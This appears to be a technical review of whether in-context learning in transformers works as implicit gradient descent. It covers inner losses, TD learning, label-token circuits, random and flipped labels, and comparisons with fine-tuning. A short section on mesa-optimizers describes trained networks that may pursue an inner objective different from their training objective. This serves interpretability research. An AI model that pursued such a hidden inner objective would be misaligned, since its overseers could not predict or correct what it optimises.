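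Transformers can in principle descend many losses besides squared loss. Theorem 13 of *Transformers as Statisticians* gives a construction for losses that are convex in the prediction, with one attention layer per step and approximation errors that grow only linearly with the number of steps. Its attention replaces the softmax with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to softmax attention with several heads. It first shows that such attention can approximate straight lines that level off at both ends, which can be combined into more complicated functions. The extended result covers ridge regression and generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. So the architecture is not a reason to presume squared loss, and these theorems do not establish which loss a trained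 transformer would descend.

### A step and a rule

A step is one update from one starting point. A rule gives an update $F(w)$ for every $w$, and a rule can fail to have any loss at all. For a smooth rule defined everywhere, a function $L$ with $F = -\nabla L$ exists exactly when the Jacobian of $F$ is symmetric at every $w$:

$$\frac{\partial F_a}{\partial w_b} = \frac{\partial F_b}{\partial w_a} \quad \text{for all } a, b.$$

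The condition is necessary because the second derivatives of $L$ don't depend on the order of differentiation. When it holds, one can recover the loss by adding up the updates along a straight line from zero:

$$L(w) = L(0) - \int_0^1 F(tw)\cdot w\;dt.$$

A rule thus determines its loss up to a constant, which a single step never does.

Many supervised rules pass this test. If a model has one output and the rule multiplies each input by a smooth function $g$ of the prediction and the label, the Jacobian is $\sum_i g'(w\cdot x_i, y_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$, where $g'$ is the derivative with respect to the prediction. This matrix is symmetric for any $g$. With several outputs, $g$ is a vector, and its own Jacobian with respect to the prediction must also be symmetric, as it is when $g$ is the label minus the predicted probability.

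Preconditioned gradient descent, which Ahn and colleagues found in linear transformers, can fail the plain test even though it descends a loss. Its update is $F = -A\nabla L$, whose Jacobian is $-A$ times the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. That product is usually not symmetric, even though the matrix of second derivatives is. But if $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, $A^{-1}F = -\nabla L$ passes. In that case, $A$ changes the metric, which is the way distance between weights is measured, and so changes which direction is steepest.

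The rescaling can also vary from point to point. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) concerns a method that, in its usual form, divides each gradient by its length. The Jacobian of the normalised rule is generally not symmetric, although every step still goes downhill on the logistic loss.

Allowing any metric that varies with $w$ would make the test too easy. An update rule would pass whenever some function always decreases along its updates, and most rules that converge have such a function. A claim about an inner loss should therefore specify the metric in advance, or at least restrict it to a small family.

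### Temporal-difference learning

Transformers can learn a rule that fails the test even with a fixed change of metric. The example comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through states and collects rewards. The value of a state is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Temporal-difference learning (TD) estimates it as $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ is a vector describing the state. After seeing $n$ transitions from $\phi_j$ to $\phi_{j+1}$ with reward $R_{j+1}$, the batch version adds

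$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j \big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi_{j+1} - w\cdot\phi_j\big)\,\phi_j.$$

The bracket has the form of a residual whose target, $R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi_{j+1}$, also depends on $w$. The TD update omits the derivative of this target with respect to $w$. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) state in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that TD is not a gradient descent algorithm.

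An example is a cycle of three states, 1 to 2 to 3 to 1, each with its own weight, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Without the step size, the update for state 3 is $R + 0.9\,w_1 - w_3$, and the update for state 1 is $R + 0.9\,w_2 - w_1$. Raising $w_1$ by one increases the update for state 3 by 0.9, but raising $w_3$ has no effect on the update for state 1, so the Jacobian is not symmetric. No constant change of metric makes the update a gradient, because the Jacobian has complex eigenvalues, and a gradient rule in a fixed metric has only real ones. An error in one state's value passes to the preceding state and continues around the cycle as it shrinks.

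TD still converges for small steps, and the squared distance from the final solution falls throughout. But TD does not follow the gradient of this squared distance in any fixed metric.

In Theorem 1 of the same paper, an $L$-layer linear transformer takes exactly $L$ such steps from $w = 0$. Each demonstration token holds a state, the discounted next state and the reward. The experimenters then trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. They did not fix any entry of the weight matrices in advance, and the result closely matched the construction for TD.

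The network could instead have learned the residual gradient method, a true gradient method that descends half the mean squared value of the bracket. This method includes the derivative of the target, which replaces the final $\phi_j$ in the update with $\phi_j - \gamma\phi_{j+1}$. It requires extra nonzero blocks in the product of the key and query matrices, but the entries in those blocks stayed close to zero on average in the trained network. The evidence for a rule without a loss is therefore about as direct as von Oswald and colleagues' evidence for squared loss in regression. However, the outer training also used TD, so we can't tell whether another training method would have produced the same inner rule.

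With a single layer, $w$ is zero, so the next-state term disappears and the update is $\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j R_{j+1}\phi_j$. This is also a step on the squared loss for predicting the immediate reward, and on the linear loss. Trained one-layer networks learned this reduced form, while networks with two to four layers learned full TD. Someone who studied only the one-layer network could reasonably conclude that it descends squared error, but that conclusion would not hold for the deeper networks.

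### Observations that separate the losses

For labels $y = \pm 1$ and a current score $s$, the gradient step on each loss multiplies $y_i x_i$ by a factor that depends on $ys$. The learning rates in the table are scaled so that all the factors equal 1 at $s = 0$.

| Loss | $ys = -1$ (wrong) | $ys = 0$ | $ys = 1$ (fitted) | $ys = 2$ (overshot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
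| Logistic | 1.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

An experiment with starting predictions of zero measures only the second column. Measuring the others requires a model with nonzero starting predictions, such as one trained on tasks with a shared signal. A demonstration that the model already fits should have its full effect under the linear loss, no effect under squared loss and a reduced effect under the logistic loss. If the prediction is too high, only squared loss reverses the sign of the effect. This reversal is the most useful result to look for, because no positive learning rate can produce it under the other two losses.

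In regression, one can also vary the label of a single demonstration until it has no effect on the answer. Under the linear loss, this neutral label is zero. Under squared loss, it is the starting prediction $w_0 \cdot x_i$, so measuring it for several inputs would reveal $w_0$. If it is zero for all of them, the result fits both the linear loss and squared loss with a zero starting point, so it can't separate the two. This version of the test assumes that the layer adds up the demonstrations' contributions. Softmax attention breaks this assumption because a demonstration with a neutral label still takes attention away from the others.

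A second step gives the same information without a special starting point. With one demonstration of length one and a step size of 1, the first step gives $ys = 1$ under every loss in the table. The second step adds 1 to $ys$ under the linear loss, 0 under squared loss, 0.54 under the logistic loss and 0.37 under the exponential loss. With a step size of 0.1, the second step adds 0.1, 0.09, 0.095 and 0.0905, in the same order. Squared and exponential loss are then almost indistinguishable, so small steps require very precise measurements.

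If the experimenter tunes a separate learning rate for each layer, the length of the second step no longer helps identify the loss. Only the relative contributions of the demonstrations can then distinguish the losses, so the prompt should contain some demonstrations that the first step fits well and some that it fits badly. A freely tuned preconditioner weakens the test further because it can also change the step's direction.

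### What the mesa-optimizer claim requires

A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs an optimisation of its own, possibly with a different objective from the one used to train it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues discussed the idea in *Risks from learned optimization in advanced machine learning systems* (2019). If in-context learning is gradient descent inside the forward pass, trained transformers seem to be mesa-optimizers, and it is important to know what they optimise.

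The attention identity alone can't show which loss a network descends, since it assigns a linear loss to every attention head. Identifying the loss requires observing the network's updates from several starting points, checking that they have symmetric derivatives in a metric chosen beforehand, and integrating them. The resulting loss should then predict updates from starting points not used to find it. Von Oswald and colleagues did something close to this for squared loss when they applied their trained layer 50 times.

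The search for a loss can fail even when a network runs an iterative learning algorithm. A network that has learned to run temporal difference (TD) learning, for example, improves its estimates layer by layer without descending the gradient of any loss. Such a network still learns, but calling it an "optimizer" is not a reason to assign it an objective. In the regression experiments, the objective is only to fit the demonstrations in the current prompt, so it changes with every prompt.

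*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a LessWrong post, argues that these papers do not show gradient descent in language models. Its author hoped to learn which losses a GPT model descends and how it infers the loss from a prompt, but found neither answer. The post accepts the result for one linear layer trained on regression, but points out that the sensitivities of deeper or softmax models never exactly match those of plain gradient descent. It also casts doubt on GD++, because a variant with tunable parameters is easier to fit to the data.

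The post's better argument is that the tasks differ. A language model continuing a list of countries and capitals has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so the earlier lines only indicate which question to answer. In the regression experiments, the question is fixed and the prompt contains all the information the model needs about the task. This difference is a good reason not to extend the squared-loss result to language models without further evidence.

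The post is less fair to the one-layer result when it argues that finding a gradient step in a linear transformer is "almost a given" because one such step on a linear model is a linear map. The layer is linear only in the query. It multiplies entries of the demonstrations together, and its weights could have combined inputs and labels in many other ways. The demand for a cosine similarity of exactly 1 suits a claim that two algorithms are identical but is too strict for a claim that one approximates the other. Even a perfect match in one layer would not distinguish between losses with the same initial slope.

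In the discussion below the post, a reader suggested that language models refine a prediction step by step, since researchers can decode increasingly accurate guesses of the next word from successive layers. The author replied that any deep network would show this, because later layers compute more useful features. A single decoder that worked at every layer would be better evidence that each layer updates one stored prediction. Decoders trained on one layer do work on others, but they are slightly less accurate, and the accuracy falls further as the distance between the layers grows. The author considered this suggestive but not convincing. Even a perfect shared decoder would show only that the layers revise a common prediction, and one would still have to measure how each revision depends on the current error.

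## Where the labels enter in a language model

In the regression experiments, the experimenters decided which numbers were inputs and which were labels. A language prompt has no such division. Take two demonstrations and a query in the sentiment template that Dai and colleagues give as an example:

*Sentence: great film. Sentiment: positive. Sentence: dull plot. Sentiment: negative. Sentence: lovely acting. Sentiment:*

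### One outer product per token

Suppose that every word and punctuation mark is one token. Each demonstration then has nine tokens: two words of the review, one label and six tokens of the template. The implicit update sums one outer product $v_i k_i^\top$ for each of the 18 demonstration tokens, only two of which are labels. The seven tokens of the query supply the starting weights.

For the first demonstration, the keys and values can contain the following:

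| Token | In the first layer | What later layers can add |
|---|---|---|
| "Sentence", ":" | the template token | nothing about the review or the label |
| "great", "film", "." | the word or mark itself | earlier words of the review |
| "Sentiment", ":" | the template token | the whole review |
| "positive" | the label word | the whole review |
| final "." | the full stop | the review and the label |

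The dual model's training set is therefore a list of 18 tokens, not two reviews with their labels. For the token "film", the training input is its key and the target is its value. That value can't contain information about the label "positive" at any layer, because the label comes later in the prompt and the causal mask hides it. In later layers, tokens in the second review can contain information about the first label, but not about the second.

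In the first layer, no term in the update links a label to a review. If we swap "positive" and "negative", the same 18 tokens go into the sum, so without position information the update is exactly the same. Position information changes the update, but only by linking each label word to its place in the prompt.

### What a label token has to contain

To treat the prompt as labelled data, a later layer needs a token whose key represents the review and whose value represents the label. The label token is the first that can do both, but an earlier layer has to copy the review into it. In the two-layer regression experiment, the copying goes in the opposite direction.

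Suppose the label token's vector after copying is $a + b$, where $a$ represents the label and $b$ the review. Its outer product has four parts:

$$(W_V a)(W_K b)^\top + (W_V b)(W_K b)^\top + (W_V a)(W_K a)^\top + (W_V b)(W_K a)^\top.$$

Only the first part resembles a supervised example, with the review as the input and the label as the target. The second does not depend on the label, the third depends only on the label, and the fourth has the label as the input and the review as the target. To isolate the first part, $W_K$ has to ignore the label and $W_V$ has to ignore the review. The query's last token also needs a query vector that matches $W_K b$ when the reviews are similar. The attention identity holds whether or not these conditions are met.

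Even the first part contains a label rather than an error. A label-tied loss, which compares the model's prediction on each demonstration with that demonstration's label, would usually need an error there, which an earlier layer would have to compute by subtracting a prediction from the label.

### What researchers have found at the label tokens

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and the larger GPT-J on sentiment, question-type, news-topic and emotion classification. In GPT2-XL, they measured the importance of each attention link by multiplying its weight by the derivative of the task loss with respect to that weight. The most important links ran from the demonstration text to the label words in early layers, and from the label words to the final token in later layers.

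They then stopped the label words from attending to earlier text. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Isolating random other words also had little effect. In deep layers, the final token's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results support the idea that information about the demonstrations gathers at the labels, but they don't separate keys from values.

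Wang and colleagues also compare attention to logistic regression. The log of the ratio between the attention on two label words is $q \cdot (k_1 - k_2)/\sqrt d$, which has the form of a logistic classifier with weights $k_1 - k_2$. Logistic regression would find those weights by minimising cross-entropy, but here they are the difference between two keys. When they added an adjustable factor for each label word and trained it on extra examples, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percent. That training descended a classification loss, but outside the forward pass.

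*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the copying to attention heads that move the representation of the text from the token just before the label into the label token. The copying is almost identical when the label is wrong, so these heads do not detect whether the label matches the text, although a later layer still could.

The most detailed evidence comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which tests three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on two-class tasks, often with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". It measures the margin in nats, as the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

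Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's margin by 7.18 nats. Copying only the label tokens' values in layers 21 to 29 from the swapped run into the original run reproduced 86 percent of that change. When the labels were kept and one demonstration's sentence was replaced with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats. The label tokens' keys in the same layers accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

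In these tasks, the label token's key represents the class of the preceding sentence and its value represents the label, as in the first part of the expansion. This is good causal evidence that trained models arrange the prompt as labelled data. However, the stored input, which about twenty heads in the middle layers write, is very coarse. With two classes, it lies along a single direction, which is the same for both labels.

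The second experiment also bears on whether the values are errors. After the replacement, the label contradicts the other demonstrations, so if the value were an error, it should have grown and strengthened the original association. In the eight most selective heads, the new values raised the margin by 0.10 nats, while the new keys lowered it by 0.55. The increase from the values is in the direction an error would produce, but it is tiny, given that copying activations from a sentence of the same class could move the margin by up to 0.06.

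Gao and Gao describe the mechanism as an associative lookup, in which upper-layer heads compare the query's class with the stored keys and copy out the matching labels. This is close to the update of the linear loss with labels as values, except that the demonstrations do not contribute independently. Each head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching label tokens, so each token gets less when there are more matches. If no label occurs twice, the heads attend to the start of the prompt instead and favour no label.

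The studies disagree about where the copying happens. Blocking attention in the first five layers had the largest effect in GPT2-XL, whereas the first seven of 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B carried almost none of the effect of changing a sentence. The models and tasks differ, and blocking attention in early layers may also damage other processing that the label words need. The newer experiment, on Llama, tests more directly which layers write the class into the label token.

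### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that wrong labels do less harm than they should if the demonstrations work as labelled data. They tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of computing the answer, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 points in classification.

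When every label was wrong, the MetaICL model kept 92 percent of the gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J lost nearly 10 percent in classification but still did better than without demonstrations. MetaICL had extra training in learning from demonstrations, yet random labels affected it least. So training with a supervised outer loss did not make the model rely on the pairing of inputs and labels.

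This counts against a label-tied loss in those models. Label noise at a rate $\rho$ below one half would be weak evidence, because it scales the expected linear update by $1 - 2\rho$ but keeps its direction. Uniformly random labels are a harder test because each class is equally likely to appear with every review, so the terms that pair labels with reviews favour no class on average. If every label is wrong, these terms favour the wrong answers. The gains that Min and colleagues measured must therefore have come mostly from something other than these terms.

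In the token-by-token sum, the review words and the template also contribute to the update under any labelling, as do the parts of a label token's outer product that don't pair the label with its review. The choice of label words also mattered. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, models that predict the label directly scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the correct set. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled demonstrations than with no demonstrations.

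Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, challenged the conclusion that models ignore the pairing of inputs with labels. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as fit in the context, and measured both accuracy and the log-likelihood of the correct label. Random labels lowered LLaMA-2-70B's log-likelihood by 0.51 on the film-review dataset SST-2 and by 0.80 on AG News. On tasks that involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one implies the other, the drop was between 0.04 and 0.29. When models given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made them do worse.

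Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why the earlier study could have missed this. A model can become much less confident without changing its answer, so accuracy is an insensitive measure. The effect also grows with the number of demonstrations and the size of the model, but the earlier study used 16 demonstrations and only one model above 20 billion parameters. For some of its models, accuracy on some tasks was already close to chance, so it could not fall much.

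They then tested whether models could tell which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task no model could have seen in training. All the models except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than chance. Only the labelled messages showed who wrote in which style, so these models can't have succeeded by recognising a familiar task alone. The result rules out the view that labels never matter, but a nearest-centroid rule, which corrects no errors, could also have learned the task.

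### Flipped labels

Consistently flipped labels contradict what the model learned in training. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in six two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the prompt should score below 50 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, and Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31 percent. Neither GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters nor Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, fell significantly below chance.

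Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the meaning of the label words. But a model that keeps its old answers may still be using the flipped labels, because an update towards them changes the answer only if it outweighs the starting weights. The model could keep its answers because the update is weak or because the prior in those weights is strong.

Kossen and colleagues found that smaller models partly adapt to flipped labels, but that their predictions level off at a lower confidence than with correct labels. They doubt that more demonstrations would close the gap. Softmax attention explains this plateau more easily than full minimisation of a label-tied loss or a plain sum of label updates, because its weights add up to one and so limit the demonstrations' total contribution. The other two don't fit the plateau, since a learner that fully minimises the loss should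 eventually fit any consistent set of labels, whatever they mean, and a plain sum would keep growing until it outweighed any fixed prior.

The order of the labels also mattered. When the prompt contained equal numbers of correctly labelled and flipped demonstrations, the predictions of Kossen and colleagues' models leaned towards whichever kind came last. Taking gradient steps on squared error one example at a time can produce this effect, because later examples correct the fit to earlier ones. Attention that favours nearby tokens also produces it, without computing any errors. In the models that Gao and Gao studied, about two dozen heads work against the most recent label, and disabling them leaves the model biased towards it.

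More recent experiments seem to contradict each other. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot learn flipped labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 92.5 percent accuracy on SST-2 with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4 percent with eight flipped ones. The paper's main measure, the "semantic override rate", counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label. No prediction can match both, so the reported rate of zero would hold for any model, and only the accuracies are informative.

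Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, report that all seven of their models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, learned flipped labels. They measured learning as the gain in agreement with the flipped labels over a prompt without demonstrations. By that measure, Krishna Kumar's Llama model also learned a great deal, since its agreement with the flipped labels on SST-2 rose from about 10 percent without demonstrations to 52.6 percent with eight. The two papers differ mostly in what they count as success, because demonstrations can make a model agree with the flipped labels much more often without making it follow them reliably.

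Mamba and Mamba2, two of the models that Wang, Tse and Zhu tested, process text without softmax attention. Their accuracy also varied with the share of correct labels, so sensitivity to labels is not specific to attention and can't by itself support a theory about which loss attention descends.

In Krishna Kumar's results, eight correct demonstrations raised accuracy on SST-2 by only 2 points over the zero-shot level of 90.4 percent, while eight flipped ones lowered it by 43 points. An error-correcting rule could produce this pattern, because it would react more strongly to labels that contradict the model's predictions. But so could equal and opposite shifts in the scores, since 90 percent of the answers were already correct and few could improve. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the shifts in log-odds.

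Following flipped labels may also depend on parts of the network outside the lookup. In one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Gao and Gao found that the heads that work against the most recent label also act on word meaning, and that this effect grew with the models' tendency to follow flipped labels. Larger models might therefore follow flipped labels partly by suppressing the words' familiar meaning, rather than by taking a larger or better step on some loss.

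### Label words without a mapping

Labels can also control the answer when they don't depend on the inputs. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight demonstrations with the same label. When that label was "cat" and the query described a dog, the models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. A learner with a label-tied loss might do the same, since always answering "cat" fits every demonstration.

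A second experiment is harder to explain as fitting. Liu labeled the demonstrations with nonsense words chosen at random from a set of five, so there was no mapping to learn. Four models still put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on these words and less than 0.2 percent on the correct answer, "dog". In the expansion of the label token's outer product, the part that contains only the label could shift probability to these words. Strong sensitivity to labels therefore doesn't by itself show that a model compares its predictions with them.

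In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could also decode the correct answer from layers 9 to 11 almost every time, even when all the labels were "cat". The final layers then replaced it. An error signal requires an earlier prediction to compare with the label, and these layers are a plausible place to look for one. However, Liu decoded the answer at the query, whose label the model doesn't have, so the result can't show whether the model makes such a comparison on the demonstrations.

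Demonstrations that do carry a mapping can override written instructions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, asked language models to sort political texts according to a codebook that defines each category. They put the most similar labelled examples in the prompt for each text. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B scored 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed the labels of the same examples but left the definitions alone, the score against the original categories fell to 0.455. When they also changed the definitions to match the new labels, the model scored 0.739 on the new mapping. Llama-3.3-70B behaved similarly.

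This is strong evidence that the pairing of texts and labels matters, because the texts and their order stayed the same. But simply taking the most common label among the 20 retrieved reports, without a language model, recovered 93 percent of Mistral's gain over the codebook alone on the test set. This vote depends only on the labels and does not descend a loss. The language models did better than the vote mainly when the leading labels had similar counts among the retrieved examples. Those cases would be a good place to look for error correction, since the vote counts every example equally.

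## Comparisons with real fine-tuning in pretrained language models

If in-context learning descends the gradient of some loss, fine-tuning the model on the same demonstrations with that loss should have a similar effect. Dai and colleagues compared the two in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six classification datasets. These covered sentiment (SST2, SST5 and MR), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), news topics (AGNews), and whether one statement follows from another (CB).

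In one condition, the prompt contained up to 32 demonstrations. In the other, it contained only the query, and the experimenters first fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with one step per example. To keep the conditions similar, they used each demonstration once, in the same order and with the same template, and updated only the matrices that produce keys and values.

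The experiments used only next-token prediction as the fine-tuning loss. Their results can therefore show that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning, but not that it descends this particular loss.

The two methods differed a lot in accuracy. These are the percentages for the smaller model:

| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | AGNews | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 70.5 | 39.3 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
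| Fine-tuned | 73.9 | 39.5 | 73.0 | 77.8 | 65.3 | 55.4 |
| In context | 92.7 | 45.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 57.1 |

On SST2, fine-tuning gained 3.4 points and in-context learning gained 22.2. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap, because the experimenters tried 36 for each dataset and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. However, they also drew seven random sets of demonstrations and kept the set that worked best for in-context learning, which gives in-context learning an advantage.

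### Measures of similarity

The first measure, recall to fine-tuning prediction, is the share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also makes. A correction here is a query that the model answers incorrectly without demonstrations but correctly after fine-tuning. The measure averaged 85.6 percent for the smaller model and 89.4 percent for the larger one.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The measure ignores queries that only the prompt corrects, so a method that answered everything correctly would score 100 percent however little it resembled fine-tuning. The smaller model's recall on SST2 was 91.8 percent, slightly below its overall in-context accuracy. A fair baseline would be the model's in-context accuracy on all the queries it gets wrong without demonstrations. Dai and colleagues don't report this figure, but the accuracies in the table imply that it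 is at least 75 percent on SST2.

For the second measure, Dai and colleagues recorded the attention output at the last token in each layer and computed how the prompt and fine-tuning each changed it. They then took the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The averages over layers and datasets were 0.186 and 0.225, compared with about zero for random changes. These similarities are clearly above zero, but they correspond to angles of almost 80 degrees.

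The experimenters also compared the attention scores that the last token gives to the query's other tokens. For the smaller model, the scores with a prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.442 to the scores after fine-tuning, compared with 0.338 to the scores before fine-tuning. A third comparison ranked the demonstration tokens by how much attention they receive from the query. Because the demonstrations aren't in the fine-tuned model's prompt, the experimenters ranked them there by comparing the query's vector with the query vectors recorded during training. The rank correlations were 0.193 and 0.214.

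Dai and colleagues also tried to improve attention by treating the values as gradients. Gradient descent with momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, so they added a decaying sum of past value vectors to the attention output. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. But the added sum contains neither keys nor the query. It gives more weight to recent tokens, which they note was already known to help language models, so the improvement doesn't require the values to be gradients.

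### Untrained models as a baseline

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the cosine measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to the same length before subtracting. This can make unrelated changes look similar. Let $z$ be the output without demonstrations, and let two random changes $r$ and $r'$ be orthogonal to $z$ and to each other, each with a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. The outputs $z + r$ and $z + r'$ are then twice as long as $z$, so after scaling the first change becomes

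$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

The second change likewise contains $-z$. This shared part gives the two a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{4\lVert z\rVert^2}=\frac14,$$

which is higher than both of the original averages. When Deutch and colleagues subtracted the outputs without scaling them, the average for fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

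They then ran the same procedure on networks that can't learn in context because nobody has trained them. One had random weights throughout. Another kept the trained embeddings and normalisation layers but had random weights elsewhere. For attention scores, they compared the changes instead of the scores themselves, since two sets of scores can be similar simply because neither has moved far from where it started. Averaged over the five datasets in this test, the similarities were:

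| Similarity to fine-tuning | Trained | Trained embeddings only | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference to the similarity for attention outputs, so that similarity can't be evidence of a learned optimisation procedure. It may come from the architecture, or from computing both changes from the same text. On attention scores, the trained model did better than the untrained one, mostly because of two of the datasets. Deutch and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the model itself. They add that the measures assume such a match in every layer, so a looser correspondence is still possible.

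Deutch and colleagues' own fine-tuning procedure, which gives each layer a separate loss based on its own prediction of the next word, came closer to in-context learning than ordinary fine-tuning did. Over six datasets, it raised the average similarity of attention output changes from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of attention score changes from 0.267 to 0.336. Ordinary fine-tuning did better only on AGNews. This is the only one of these comparisons that changed the loss, and its result slightly favours errors that a layer could compute from the layers below it. But the procedure produces much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that their size explains the improvement.

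The changes produced by the two kinds of fine-tuning also had little in common, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets. Two procedures can therefore both resemble in-context learning to this degree without resembling each other, so scores of 0.1 or 0.2 are a poor basis for choosing between losses.

### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues compared outputs instead of internal vectors. They gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AGNews in different orders and recorded the probability it assigned to each word in its vocabulary. They then calculated the standard deviation of each word's probability across orders and summed these. They repeated the measurement after training the model on the demonstrations with full-batch gradient descent, SGD and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. In-context learning was far more sensitive to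 order than training with any of these methods.

Full-batch gradient descent is expected to ignore the order of the examples, since it adds up all their gradients before each step. Deutch and colleagues reply that the discrepancy with in-context learning disappears if the model trains on the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' work. In Shen and colleagues' test, SGD was still much less sensitive to order than in-context learning, but they trained for 200 epochs and measured the model only every 20. They also found that SGD's sensitivity declined as training went on. They did not measure a single pass, which would be a better match for reading a prompt once because no later examples dilute the effect of the last one.

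Sensitivity to order is also weak evidence about which loss is involved. If the keys and values are fixed, steps on the linear loss give the same total in any order, while steps taken one example at a time on squared error or cross-entropy do not. But in a language model the keys and values also depend on the order, so even the linear loss is compatible with strong order effects. Shen and colleagues leave open whether in-context learning in pretrained models is equivalent to gradient descent.

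### Fine-tuning a transformer trained on regression

The closest reported match between implicit updates and fine-tuning comes from an experiment in the 2026 version of *Learning without training*. Both lowered the test loss in similar ways and changed the feed-forward weights in similar directions. But the model was a transformer trained on linear regression, not a language model.

The comparison is more direct than that of Dai and colleagues because it concerns weight changes, not their effect on attention outputs. However, the implicit update is a column times a row, and the row is the attention output at the query. The SGD update to the first feed-forward matrix for a single example has the same form, with an error as the column and the attention output at that example as the row. If attention outputs are similar across tokens, the two matrices will be partly aligned whatever the columns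 contain. An untrained baseline could reveal this, but the experiment has none. The model was also trained specifically to do regression in context, which is where one would most expect agreement.

### The inverse frequency effect

Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning tests the whole procedure at once. In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) used a test from psycholinguistics to examine more narrowly whether a model's response to an example depends on how well it predicted that example.

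English speakers can describe giving with a double-object sentence, such as "The doctor gave the judge a book", or a prepositional one, such as "The doctor gave a book to the judge". People who have just encountered one structure are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even with different words. Psychologists call this structural priming, and they call the first sentence the prime. Verbs differ in which structure they usually take, and "give" usually takes the double object. Priming is stronger when the prime uses the structure that is less common for its verb, which is called the inverse frequency effect.

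An error signal predicts the effect. Suppose a model assigns the prepositional structure a probability of 20 percent after one verb and 80 percent after another, and then reads a prepositional sentence with each. Under cross-entropy, the error is one minus the probability of what occurred, or 0.8 for the first verb and 0.2 for the second. All else equal, the first sentence moves the model's preference for the structure four times as far. If the value vector instead contains a fixed representation of the structure, as it does when labels serve as values under the linear loss, both sentences move the preference equally. The transient activation theory of human priming also predicts equal shifts, because it holds that a recently used structure stays active for a while, however surprising it was.

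Zhou and colleagues used 22 verbs and 92,400 pairs of prime and target sentences that shared no content words. They measured each verb's bias from the model's probabilities for the two structures. They then put a prime before each target and divided the probability of the target's prepositional version by the total for both versions to get its share. They fitted a line to this share against the prime verb's bias towards the prepositional structure.

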